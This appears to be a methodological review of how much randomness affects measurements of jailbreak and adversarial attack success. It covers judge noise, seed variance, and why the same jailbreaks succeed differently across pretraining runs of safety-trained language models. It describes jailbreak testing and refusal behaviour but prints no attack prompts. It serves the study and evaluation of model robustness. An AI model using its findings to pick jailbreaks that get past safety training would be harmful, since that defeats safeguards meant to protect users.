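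Nguyen and colleagues see this as a sign that unsafe behaviour can remain behind an initial refusal. That may be right, but some of the responses were incoherent or off-topic. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of K harmless responses with probability 1 − (1 − f)^K. With 100 responses, an error rate of 0.7% would produce the 50% figure even if no response were harmful. Telling these explanations apart would require reading the responses that the judge flagged.

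Larsen measured noise in the judge by finding requests for which a model gave exactly the same text with all five seeds at temperature 0. Any difference in the labels for these identical responses must come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama 3.1 8B, but 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. The same judge can be much noisier on one model's responses than on another's, so measuring its noise on only one model may underestimate it for others.

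The test also showed that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee repeatable responses. Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text for only 17.6% of requests, which Larsen attributes to rounding on the GPU. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) also tested this by sending 20 harmless prompts, ten times each, to two commercial models at temperature 0. The rate of exact matches was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

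Fixing the judge's randomness makes its labels repeatable, but the judge can still make the same errors every time. The choice of judge is part of the measurement scheme and can have a large effect on the results. Two of Larsen's judges both labelled the same 35,005 responses, and one labelled 5.6% as full compliance while the other labelled 8.3%. For one of the eight attacks in the benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues, the success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under the judge that scored content. Many of the responses contained none of the listed refusal phrases but did not answer the request.

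### Counting only consistent successes

To remove lucky successes, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict several times in a row. They tested four attacks on five open models. Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, the number of verdicts required made no difference, so they concluded that the judge's randomness caused the whole decline.

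They take this as evidence that a single verdict exaggerates success. But the stricter rule is also biased, because one mistaken "safe" verdict overrides nine correct ones. A response that the judge labels harmful 90% of the time will be labelled harmful in all ten checks only 35% of the time.

In the most extreme case reported, an attack's success rate under the ten-verdict rule was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1.0. This fall could occur even if the judge still called each of those successful responses harmful 91% of the time. Under the same assumption, a single verdict would give a success rate of about 78%. Taking the majority of several verdicts would reduce the noise without counting a response as a failure because of one wrong verdict, but it would not correct errors that the judge makes most of the time.

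Monteuuis and colleagues also ran each attack with five seeds. The success rate usually varied by no more than 20 points between seeds, but in one configuration it varied by 50. Since the attacks' ranking stayed the same, they say the seed "need not be reported" in papers that only compare attacks. For papers that report absolute success rates, they recommend averaging over at least three seeds.

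This advice is hard to accept on their evidence. They report using ten prompts for the comparison, so one changed result moves the score by 10 percentage points. Suppose two attacks have true success rates of 80% and 70% on every prompt. With ten prompts and one seed each, the worse attack would score higher about one time in five, and the two would tie almost as often. Attacks with very different true rates may well keep the same order over five seeds, but that doesn't show that attacks with closer rates would.

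An appendix to the paper gives the number of prompts as 1,000, which contradicts the main text. If the larger number were correct, a 50-point difference between seeds would be far too big to omit. The seed value alone is useful only to readers who want to rerun the attack exactly. Other readers need the number of seeds and the spread of results across them, even when the paper only ranks attacks.

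### A protocol for measuring attack randomness

The experimenter can measure the attack's randomness and reduce its bias with the same set of runs:

1. Give the attack the same budget on every model. State it as restarts and steps for an image classifier, or as the total number of responses for a language model. Equal numbers of responses don't always mean equal computation, so record the computing time as well.
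2. Run the whole attack with several seeds, and use the same seeds and test inputs for every model. If the attack learns from its earlier attempts, treat each complete run as one attempt.
3. Save every altered image or response. Use one judge with the same version, instructions and temperature throughout, and have it label some of the saved responses again to measure its noise.
4. Have a person check the judge's successes. For 50 requests, this may take no more than 50 checks per model, because one confirmed success is enough for each request. A further check on a sample of the responses that the judge called safe will show how many successes it misses.
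5. Plot robust accuracy, or attack success rate, against the number of attempts, and report the spread between attack seeds at the full budget.

For the plot, the experimenter doesn't need new runs for every budget. If M independent attempts on an input included s successes, the chance that N attempts picked at random from them all failed is

C(M − s, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success in ten attempts, the formula gives 126/252, or 50%, for a budget of five. Averaging over the inputs gives an unbiased estimate of robust accuracy at each budget up to M. Estimating p as s/M and putting it into the restart formula would give 59% for the same input, and on average this method makes the model look too robust.

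The formula needs all M attempts, but most attacks stop at the first success to save time. In that case, the experimenter can record the attempt on which the attack succeeded for each input and count how many inputs survived each budget of attempts. This also gives a curve, though a noisier one.

If the curve is still falling steeply at the full budget, the score depends heavily on how many attempts the experimenter made. If it has levelled off, this attack has probably found most of what it can find, and the experimenter should try a different kind of attack before treating the score as the model's robustness. When the curves of two models cross, neither model is more robust at every budget, so the experimenter has to state the number of attempts when ranking them.

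The spread between attack seeds also shows how much of the difference between trained models is measurement noise. This affects how to divide a fixed budget between training more models and attacking each one more times.

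## A full separation in safety-trained language models

Chang and colleagues tested whether the same jailbreaks would work on a language model if its developer pretrained it again on the same text and repeated the safety training. They combined a nested design, share-one comparisons and same-seed reruns, and measured robustness in all three.

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of text, the corpus. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The pretrained models, or base models, came from DataDecide, a public collection from the Allen Institute for AI. For each of 25 corpora, DataDecide has three models with 1 billion parameters. Each model's seed set both its initial weights and the order of its training data. Chang and colleagues post-trained each of these 75 base models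 twice using Tülu 3, a public recipe that includes examples of refusals. The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

```
25 corpora
    3 pretraining runs on each corpus
        2 post-training seeds for each run  =  150 models
```

Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, giving about 9.6 million responses across all models. Of the prompts, 1,212 consisted of one of 300 harmful requests inside one of 91 reusable jailbreak templates. The other 2,000 came from WildJailbreak, a public collection. A judge model, WildGuard, classified each response as a refusal or not.

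### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

To compare two models, Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation r between their non-refusal rates on the individual prompts. But 20 sampled responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, and this noise would keep even two identical models from reaching a correlation of 1. They therefore measured how well each model agrees with itself:

h = correlation between the rates from its odd-numbered and even-numbered responses

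reliability ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_a × ρ_b)

The second line converts h, the correlation between halves of ten responses, into the correlation expected between full sets of 20. If h is 0.896, for example, the reliability is 0.945, which is typical of these models. On one corpus, the rates of two models from the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.930 before correction, and dividing by 0.945 gives a corrected correlation of 0.984.

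The correction passed a check in which Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models again from the same base models with the same seeds, changing only how the GPUs divided up the work. The corrected correlation between the old and new versions averaged 0.9999, so rerun noise in post-training has almost no effect on which jailbreaks work.

### Which jailbreaks work

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | 95% interval |
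|---|---|---|
| Corpus and pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| Corpus only | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

Switching to another pretraining run on the same corpus lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the corpus lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 corpora.

These are share-one comparisons, so the differences between the rows can be used to divide the variation in success rates by source. If every model's rates are about equally spread out, roughly 78% of the variation across prompts is common to all 150 models, 3% comes from the corpus, 17% from the pretraining run and 2% from the post-training seed. The pretraining run therefore accounts for most of the variation that differs between models.

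The paper's title, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, is a little too strong. On the 10% of prompts that worked best against one model, a model from another run on the same corpus failed to refuse 93% as often as the first model. Complete reversals were rare. On average, about seven prompts had a non-refusal rate of at least 90% on one model and at most 10% on the other.

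The run matters more for finer details, such as whether a particular template works unusually well with a particular request. To isolate this, Chang and colleagues took the prompts built from templates, estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, and subtracted both effects. What remained had a correlation of 0.946 within a run, 0.421 between runs on the same corpus and 0.365 between corpora.

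Rankings of attacks also change between pretraining runs. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs that differed in post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. Some of these changes are to be expected, because each template was scored on just 5 to 24 prompts. However, larger leads also reversed. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order was reversed on the other model in 2.2% of cases within a pretraining run and in 25.3% of cases between runs on the same corpus. A researcher who compares two attacks on a single model could easily mistake a quirk of that model for a real difference between the attacks.

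The rates can identify a run. For each of the 75 runs, Chang and colleagues took one post-trained model and looked for its closest match among the models with the other post-training seed. They found the right run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. The same method identified the corpus of an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 cases.

The small effect of the corpus depends on which corpora are compared. Many of the 25 are filtered versions or mixtures of the same few sources. One of the more unusual ones keeps only the 3% of documents that a classifier for educational text scores highest. Models trained on it had a correlation of 0.794 with models from other runs on the same corpus, but only 0.647 with models trained on other corpora. This drop of 0.146 is close to the 0.179 effect of a new run on that corpus. Corpora that differ more, such as ones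 in different languages, might have a larger effect than a new run.

### How often jailbreaks work

The correlations would not change if a corpus lowered a model's chance of refusing each prompt by five points, so Chang and colleagues analysed the average non-refusal rate separately. They divided its variance among the three levels of the design. The table also gives the result with a second judge, Qwen3Guard.

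| Source | Share of variance, WildGuard | 95% interval | Share of variance, Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 49% | 12% to 70% | 23% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% | 49% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% | 28% |

With WildGuard as the judge, the corpus appears to matter most for the average, although it hardly affects which prompts work. But the intervals overlap a great deal, and with Qwen3Guard the pretraining run appears to matter most. The correlations depend much less on the judge. With either one, the estimated shares of the variation not common to all models are about 14% for the corpus, 78% for the pretraining run and 7% for the post-training seed. The finding about which jailbreaks work is therefore much more reliable than the 49% figure.

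The models' averages didn't differ much. By WildGuard's labels, the standard deviation was 3.5 points for corpora, 2.7 for runs and 2.1 for post-training seeds. When Chang and colleagues compared two corpora using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

The post-training seed accounts for a larger share of the differences in the average than of the differences in which prompts work. According to Chang and colleagues, Fraser and colleagues (2025) also found that a model's overall harmfulness changes with the seed when it is fine-tuned on harmless data.

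### Reruns with the same seed

The three runs on each corpus differ in their initial weights, data order and rounding errors, so we can't tell from the 150 models which of these is responsible. To find out, Chang and colleagues pretrained four more models on one corpus, each taking about four days on eight GPUs. In the table, A and B are the draws from two of DataDecide's seeds.

| Base model | Initial weights | Data order | Pretrained by |
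|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | A | A | DataDecide |
| Original 2 | B | B | DataDecide |
| Partial rerun 1 | A | B | Chang and colleagues |
| Partial rerun 2 | B | A | Chang and colleagues |
| Two same-seed reruns | A | A | Chang and colleagues |

The originals and the partial reruns form a factorial design with two initialisations and two data orders. Chang and colleagues post-trained every base model with four seeds, so each figure for a pair of base models in the next table averages 16 comparisons.

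| What the base models share | Each pair of base models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 0.851, 0.793 | 0.822 |
| Data order only | 0.800, 0.843 | 0.822 |
| Neither | 0.830, 0.815 | 0.823 |
| Both (same-seed reruns) | 0.839, 0.842, 0.851 | 0.844 |
| Everything (the same base model) | | 0.985 |

Models that share only their initial weights or only their data order agree no more than models that share neither, so neither source on its own tends to produce particular weak points. The weak points might still depend on a particular combination of the two, which no two base models in the factorial design share. The same-seed reruns test this because they share both, but their correlation is only 0.844, far below the 0.985 for models built on the same base model.

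The remaining noise is not controlled by any seed. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues started three runs from identical weights on the same type of GPU. The weights differed by a few parts per million after one step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of full training, the same-seed reruns were about 94% as far from each other and from the original as two runs with different seeds. Summers and Dinneen found the same instability in image classifiers, but here it changes which attacks succeed.

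So a model's weak points depend on the combined random draws and rounding errors of its particular pretraining run. The initial weights have a large total effect but a main effect too small to detect. Redrawing them alone lowers the correlation from 0.985 to 0.822, but it falls to 0.844 even when nothing is redrawn. A developer who wants another model with the same weak points has to keep the trained weights, because reusing the seed isn't enough.

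Sharing a seed may still raise the correlation slightly. Different-seed pairs averaged 0.814 on this corpus, 0.030 below the same-seed figure. But that average includes an unusually low correlation of 0.793, from a pair in which neither model used the seed that Chang and colleagues reran. The six different-seed pairs that include the original model or one of its same-seed reruns average 0.824, which reduces the advantage to 0.020. On harmless prompts there is no advantage, as the correlation is 0.819 for the same seed and 0.851 for different ones.

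Chang and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity across runs. In a safety-trained model, harmful and harmless requests produce different activity on average, and this difference defines the refusal direction. For each prompt, they measured how far one model's activity lay along this direction, then adjusted it to match the value from a model from another run. Adjusting this single number per prompt raised the correlation between the two models from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90, closing about half of the gap to the correlation within a run. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the correlation fell. Much of the difference between runs therefore seems to lie in how strongly each prompt triggers refusal, at least on the one corpus they tested.

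### How far to trust the inference

The matching averages from the partial reruns are weaker evidence than they seem. Each comes from only two pairs of base models, and pairs that share the same source differ by as much as 0.058. Chang and colleagues give an interval of about ±0.008 for the effect of sharing the initial weights, but they calculated it by resampling prompts, so it doesn't account for variation between pretraining runs. When they instead left out one base model at a time, the standard errors of the differences were between 0.040 and 0.062. The gap they want to explain is 0.162, so the partial reruns alone can't rule out a sizeable main effect of the initial weights.

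The same-seed reruns are stronger evidence, because a main effect of either source would have raised their correlation too. But they all use the same seed and corpus, and results from another seed might be easier or harder to reproduce.

Differences in hardware could also lower the correlation and hide a small benefit from sharing a source. Every pair that shares only the initial weights or only the data order compares a model from DataDecide's computers with one from Chang and colleagues' own, while the pairs that share neither don't mix hardware in this way. The two same-seed reruns, which ran on the same hardware, agreed with each other 0.011 more closely than the first agreed with the original (interval −0.001 to 0.023). Hardware could therefore hide an effect of about 0.02, but not one large enough to explain the gap.

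Chang and colleagues confirmed that their initial weights matched DataDecide's exactly. They also checked the data order for seed A but could not check it for seed B. If they reproduced seed B's order incorrectly, one of the two pairs in the "data order only" row did not share a data order.

The judge, WildGuard, misses many refusals. On a sample of responses from the 150 models, it counted 55% as non-refusals, while two of the paper's authors, labelling by hand, counted 30%. If it overcounted equally on every prompt, the correlations wouldn't change. But models from the same run often give nearly identical responses, and if the judge makes the same mistake on those responses, the models look more alike than they are.

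To test this, the two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. With their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher within a run than between runs, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.294. With WildGuard's labels for the same responses, the difference was 0.203. So the effect doesn't come only from WildGuard's labelling, but WildGuard may exaggerate it, and four models are too few to show by how much.

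Every model received the same list of prompts, so the experiment didn't include any randomness from an attack's search for prompts. The only randomness in the test came from sampling responses, and the correction removes that noise. An attack that searches for new prompts against each model might succeed about equally often on all of them, but with different prompts.

Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety examples in the post-training data with others from public sources. Within the new set of models, the pretraining run mattered as much as before, with a gap of 0.178. But when they compared models that shared a pretraining run and differed in safety data, the correlation was 0.558, well below the 0.811 they had predicted it would exceed. Changing the safety data therefore changed the weak points more than a new pretraining run did.

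Nearly all of this drop came from the WildJailbreak prompts, where the correlation was 0.390, against 0.821 on the template prompts. The old safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak, so removing them probably affected those prompts especially strongly. The claim that the pretraining run matters most holds only among models with the same safety training. Switching to new safety data changes the training scheme rather than drawing a new sample under the same scheme.

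It's also unclear whether the result applies to the far larger models that companies deploy, because the gap between runs showed no consistent trend with size. The gap was 0.204 with 150 million parameters, 0.211 with 300 million and 0.171 with 1 billion. When Chang and colleagues counted harmful responses instead of non-refusals, the gap rose with size, from 0.064 to 0.165.

### Other collections of pretraining runs

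Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide more seeds per model but no safety training. They added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, making ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured accuracy, gender bias and internal representations, not robustness. Their main runs changed the initial weights and the data together. The software shuffled whole documents before packing them into sequences, so each data seed changed the contents of the training sequences as well as their order.

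Most seeds had similar average accuracy but differed in their individual answers. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden jumps in their training loss. An unusual run is easier to recognise among ten than among the three that Chang and colleagues had for each corpus.

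The PolyPythias collection also includes runs that separate the two sources. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used six of these runs, all of 160-million-parameter models. Three differed only in their initial weights and three only in their data order. The researchers estimated how far each training example in a sample moved the model towards its final weights. Literary texts tended to contribute more early in training, and scientific and technical texts later. This pattern was highly consistent across initial weights and varied somewhat more across data orders.

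The two sources made no detectable difference in Chang and colleagues' partial reruns, but this doesn't contradict the study by Nishida and colleagues. That study measured the influence of training data, not robustness, and had only three runs for each source. It also sampled examples from the data the model was training on at the time, so a new data order changed both the training and the examples being measured.

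These six runs could be used to check the partial reruns with little compute. An experimenter could give them all the same safety training and test them on the same jailbreaks. Post-training and testing a model of about this size took Chang and colleagues 16 GPU-hours, while pretraining a 1-billion-parameter rerun took about 745. The experimenter would also need some same-seed reruns at this size. The main drawback is that such small models refuse few jailbreaks even after safety training, which leaves less room for them to differ. WildGuard classified 78% of responses at 150 million parameters as non-refusals.

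## How many training runs, attack runs and test inputs are needed

Few teams have the resources to repeat every part of a robustness experiment many times. They have to choose between training another model, attacking the existing models again and adding test inputs. The best choice depends on whether the results vary most across models, attack runs or inputs.

### Dividing a budget between models and attacks

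Suppose an experimenter trains m models, attacks each one k times on the same n test inputs, and averages all the robust accuracies. The variance of that average is

s_model²/m + s_attack²/(mk) + s_input²/n

where s_model is the standard deviation between trained models, s_attack is the standard deviation between attacks on the same model, and s_input describes how much the test inputs differ in difficulty. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

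Leaving the test inputs aside for now, suppose s_model is 2 points and s_attack is 0.5.

| Models | Attacks per model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 50 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.65 |

Running fifty attacks on one model is hardly better than running one, because k, the number of attack runs per model, appears only in the attack term of the variance. Training more models shrinks both terms. Neither more attack runs nor more models will remove the bias of a weak attack.

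The best number of attacks per model also depends on what each step costs:

best k = (s_attack / s_model) × √(cost of training a model / cost of one attack)

If training takes as much computing as 100 attacks, the best number of attacks per model here is k = 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so two or three are enough.

The variance formula assumes new attack draws for every model. If the same k seeds are used to attack every model, a seed that is strong against all of them shifts the average, and training more models doesn't correct this. Sharing seeds is still useful for comparing two defences, because the shift affects both and largely cancels in the difference.

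The same arithmetic applies to pretraining and post-training. Chang and colleagues found that using one language model to estimate the average non-refusal rate for its corpus gives a standard error of 3.44 points. Averaging three models from separate pretraining runs reduces this to 1.99. The improvement matters because the averages for different corpora have a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. If the variation between models and between corpora is roughly normal, comparing two corpora with one model each gives the wrong order about 25% of the time, close to the 23.4% they observed. With three models each, it would be about 16%.

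Their standard deviations were 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 between post-training seeds. Four post-training seeds on a single pretraining run would give a standard error of 2.9 points, while two pretraining runs with one seed each would give 2.4. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 12 pretraining runs with one post-training seed each, or nine with four each. A pretraining run took about 745 GPU-hours, and post-training and testing a model took about 32, so the nine-run design would need about 7,900 GPU-hours and the 12-run design about 9,300. The 12-run design is better for an experimenter who downloads the pretrained models, because it needs only a third as much post-training and testing.

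### Estimating the variances from a pilot experiment

The experimenter can estimate s_model and s_attack from a small nested experiment. In this example, four models face three attacks each:

| Model | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 47% | 48% | 47% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 53% | 51% | 3 |
| 3 | 48% | 49% | 50% | 49% | 1 |
| 4 | 52% | 53% | 54% | 53% | 1 |

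The average of the four variances estimates s_attack², which is 1.5. The variance of the four means is 6.67. Subtracting the attack noise, as in the nested design described earlier, leaves

s_model² = 6.67 − 1.5/3 = 6.17

so s_model is about 2.5 points and s_attack about 1.2. The standard error of the overall average is √(6.67/4) = 1.29 points. This calculation doesn't need the subtraction, because attack noise is part of the uncertainty in the average. Treating the 12 scores as independent results would give 0.74 points, which is much too small.

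The separate estimates help in planning the main experiment. Four models with six attacks each would give a standard error of 1.27 points, while eight models with one attack each would give 0.98.

With few models, the subtraction can give a negative variance estimate. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which separates sources of noise in the scores of game-playing agents, reports negative estimates as zero. This is reasonable as long as readers don't take a zero as proof that the models are equally robust, since the true variance may be too small for the pilot to detect.

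### How precisely a few runs measure a spread

A standard deviation is itself an estimate. If the results are roughly normal, its relative error with n runs is about

1 / √(2(n − 1))

The table also gives the 95% interval for the true standard deviation when the measured one is 2 points.

| Runs | Relative error | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 1.0 to 12.6 |
| 5 | 35% | 1.2 to 5.7 |
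| 10 | 24% | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| 25 | 14% | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| 100 | 7% | 1.8 to 2.3 |

With errors this large, three seeds per source are too few to rank the sources. Suppose an experimenter redraws the initial weights three times and the data order three times, and the true variance from one source is R times that from the other. The estimates will be in the wrong order with probability 1/(1 + R), which is a third when R = 2 and still a fifth when R = 4. If the true variances are equal, one estimate will be at least three times the other in half of such experiments.

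With three runs per source, one measured standard deviation has to be more than 6.2 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. An 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference in variance requires about 66 runs per source, and a twofold difference in standard deviation requires about 18. If a few runs fail completely, the results are far from normally distributed and more runs are needed.

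Estimates from three seeds changed greatly with more seeds in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes that an AI agent stores for itself. The topic, which varied with the seed, accounted for 2% of the variance with three seeds and 69% with six more. One model seemed the least error-prone with three seeds, at an estimated rate of 0.150, but the estimate rose to 0.729 with seven.

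Pooling runs from different configurations can give a more precise estimate of the noise without many repeats of any one configuration. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models in 16 configurations, one with five runs and the other 15 with two each. Half the squared difference between two runs gives a very rough estimate of the variance. Adding the 15 pairs to the five repeated runs gave as much information about the noise as 20 runs of one configuration, and reduced the relative error from 35% to 16%. The study measured loss, not robustness.

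Pooling assumes that every configuration is equally noisy. That may be reasonable for small changes to one training method, but two defences can have very different spreads, and a pooled estimate of the spread would then be too large for one and too small for the other.

### Noise from the test inputs

The term s_input²/n doesn't depend on the number of models or attacks. A test set that happens to contain unusually easy images raises the score of every model.

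s_input is the standard deviation, across inputs, of the share of model and attack combinations under which each input is classified correctly. At 50% robust accuracy, s_input is at most 50 points, and it reaches that maximum when every attack on every model gives the same result for a given image. The test-set error is then 50/√1,000 = 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 0.5 with 10,000. In the earlier example with five models and one attack each, testing on 1,000 such images would raise the standard error from 0.92 to 1.8 points. Collecting more test images would then help more than training more models.

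Rerunning the experiment with new seeds doesn't reveal this error, because the test inputs stay the same. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images and video, ran one model with three seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks tested. It warns against using these figures to compare models, since they leave out the variation that comes from the choice of test items.

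*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that resampling the test inputs holds the trained models fixed, so the resulting interval leaves out the variation that retraining would produce. That variation can be larger than the sampling error from the test inputs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model, tested it on 1,000 questions, and found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice the ±3.4-point sampling error from the questions. An interval for robust accuracy should therefore include both.

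Testing two defences on the same images cancels much of the test-set noise in their comparison. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attacked images, 80 are classified correctly only by defence A, 50 only by defence B, and the rest have the same result with both. A's accuracy is then 3 points higher. Only the 130 images with different results add noise to this difference, and its standard error from sampling test images is about 1.1 points. If each defence had been tested on its own 1,000 images and scored about 50%, the standard error would have been about 2.2 points.

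### The split-test check

Some inputs are hard for every model, while others are hard only for particular models. The second kind makes models differ on one test set even if they would be equally robust on a much larger one. The experimenter can check for this without any new runs:

1. Divide the test inputs at random into two halves.
2. Calculate every model's robust accuracy on each half.
3. Calculate the covariance between the two sets of scores. If the inputs are independent, this estimates the variance in true robust accuracy between models.
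4. Repeat with other random divisions and average the results.

If the models differ only by luck on particular inputs, a high score on one half won't predict a high score on the other, and the covariance will be close to zero.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan tested whether networks that do better on one set of test images also do better on another. He trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times with different seeds and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of networks with the highest clean accuracy on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was not above average on the second. Choosing the seed with the best test score would have raised the reported accuracy without producing a more accurate classifier.

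He also derived a formula that uses the full test set:

true variance between models = n/(n − 1) × (variance of test accuracy − sum of each input's variance / n²)

Each test input has a variance of p(1 − p) across models, where p is the share of models that classify it correctly. Summing this over all n test inputs and dividing by n² gives the variance that test accuracy would have if the models' errors on different inputs were independent. Any variance beyond that comes from models that do better or worse on many inputs at once. In Jordan's experiment, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.033 points.

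The seeds made a real difference in other settings. The table gives his estimates in percentage points, again without any attack.

| Training | SD on the test set | Estimated true SD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned on paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned on paraphrases | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The real differences between classifiers were also larger on shifted test data. Across 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, the true standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary validation images and 0.257 points on sketches.

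For two-class problems, Jordan also gives a simpler estimate of the test-set variance, which is about the error rate divided by 2n. It needs only one training run, but it is poorly suited to robust accuracy. It assumes that among images that, say, 35% of networks classify as cats, about 35% really are cats. This is unlikely to hold under attack, because attacks are designed to make networks misclassify images.

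### The split-test check on certified robustness

Le and Cao applied the check to certified robustness, using ten models per dataset and 100 test inputs split in half. The last column of the table gives the spread without the part that doesn't carry over between halves. It is the standard deviation multiplied by √(2r/(1 + r)), where r is the correlation between halves.

| Dataset | Allowed change ε | Mean certified | SD (points) | Correlation between halves | Adjusted SD (points) |
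|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.989 | 22.2 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.986 | 28.8 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.966 | 20.3 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.834 | 5.7 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.416 | 3.8 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.311 | 4.1 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.455 | 5.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.576 | 5.1 |
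| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.733 | 10.9 |

On MNIST, almost all of the spread persists on other test inputs, so a larger test set would hardly reduce it. On the Mars pictures, up to about half of the variance came from the particular inputs, but the Mars correlations are very imprecise. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.311 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8.

The paper reports the correlations inconsistently. Its discussion of earlier work compares 96.3% and 45.5% with Jordan's result, but its summary of findings gives minimums of 96.6% and 31.1%, which match its table. The table lists 45.5% at ε = 0.0007 and doesn't include 96.3%.

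Clean accuracy does vary less, with a standard deviation of only 0.057 points on MNIST, but the experiment exaggerated the difference. Le and Cao stopped training each model when it reached 99.4% test accuracy, which kept the accuracies close together.

The experiment doesn't separate the sources of randomness, and it also can't show how much the models differ in resistance to attack. A proof can fail even when no harmful change to the input exists, so some models may be just as robust as others but harder to verify. Attacking the uncertified inputs would help to distinguish these cases. A successful attack would confirm a weakness, but inputs with neither a proof nor a successful attack would remain undecided.

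### Comparing two defences

Suppose we train five models with each of two defences, the scores for each defence have a standard deviation of 2 points, and one defence's mean score is 1 point higher. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from −1.9 to 3.9 points. The difference isn't significant, but the experiment hasn't shown that the defences are equally good, because the interval includes a lead of almost 4 points.

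To conclude that the defences are practically equal, the experimenter has to decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter. If it is 1 point, the whole interval has to lie between −1 and 1, which would take about 32 models per defence even if the measured difference were exactly zero. With the same standard deviation, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference requires about four models per defence if the difference is 5 points, 17 if it is 2 points and 64 if it is 1 point.

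Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness whose largest reported improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None gave confidence intervals, which is a serious problem. Le and Cao argue that the improvements are unconvincing because their own models varied by more than this from seed to seed. But those models had no special defence, and models trained to be certifiable may vary much less. For Mars frost, Le and Cao also based the comparison on the largest of six standard deviations, 11.8 points. The other five were between 4.9 and 6.3, smaller than several of the improvements.

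In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, as described earlier, RepNoise did better than BECON on only the first of three seeds, both in the 20-epoch attack and in one with a different learning rate. These are the harmful scores from the second attack, where lower is better:

| Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
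| BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

The paper calls the two methods "comparable" here because their means differ by only 0.75 points. But the 95% interval for that difference extends about 50 points either way, so the data are compatible with a very large advantage for either method. In the 20-epoch attack, BECON's average was 6.8 points better, but the interval extends about 36 points either way, so the three seeds don't establish that BECON is better.

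They do give some evidence that RepNoise is less consistent than BECON. Its standard deviation was 9 times BECON's in the 20-epoch attack and 25 times in the other. Both ratios exceed the 6.2 needed for significance if the scores are roughly normally distributed.

The choice of what to rerun also favoured BECON. On the first seed, RepNoise had won in four attack settings. The researchers reran the two where its lead was largest, and none of those where BECON had won. A score that is unusually good on one seed will tend to be worse on new ones, so rerunning only the comparisons a method lost is likely to improve its record even if the two methods are equally good.

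An experimenter would need about 38 seeds per defence to have an 80% chance of confirming a 6.8-point difference in the 20-epoch attack. Because RepNoise's results vary much more than BECON's, 42 RepNoise runs and five BECON runs would give about the same precision, for a total of 47 runs instead of 76.

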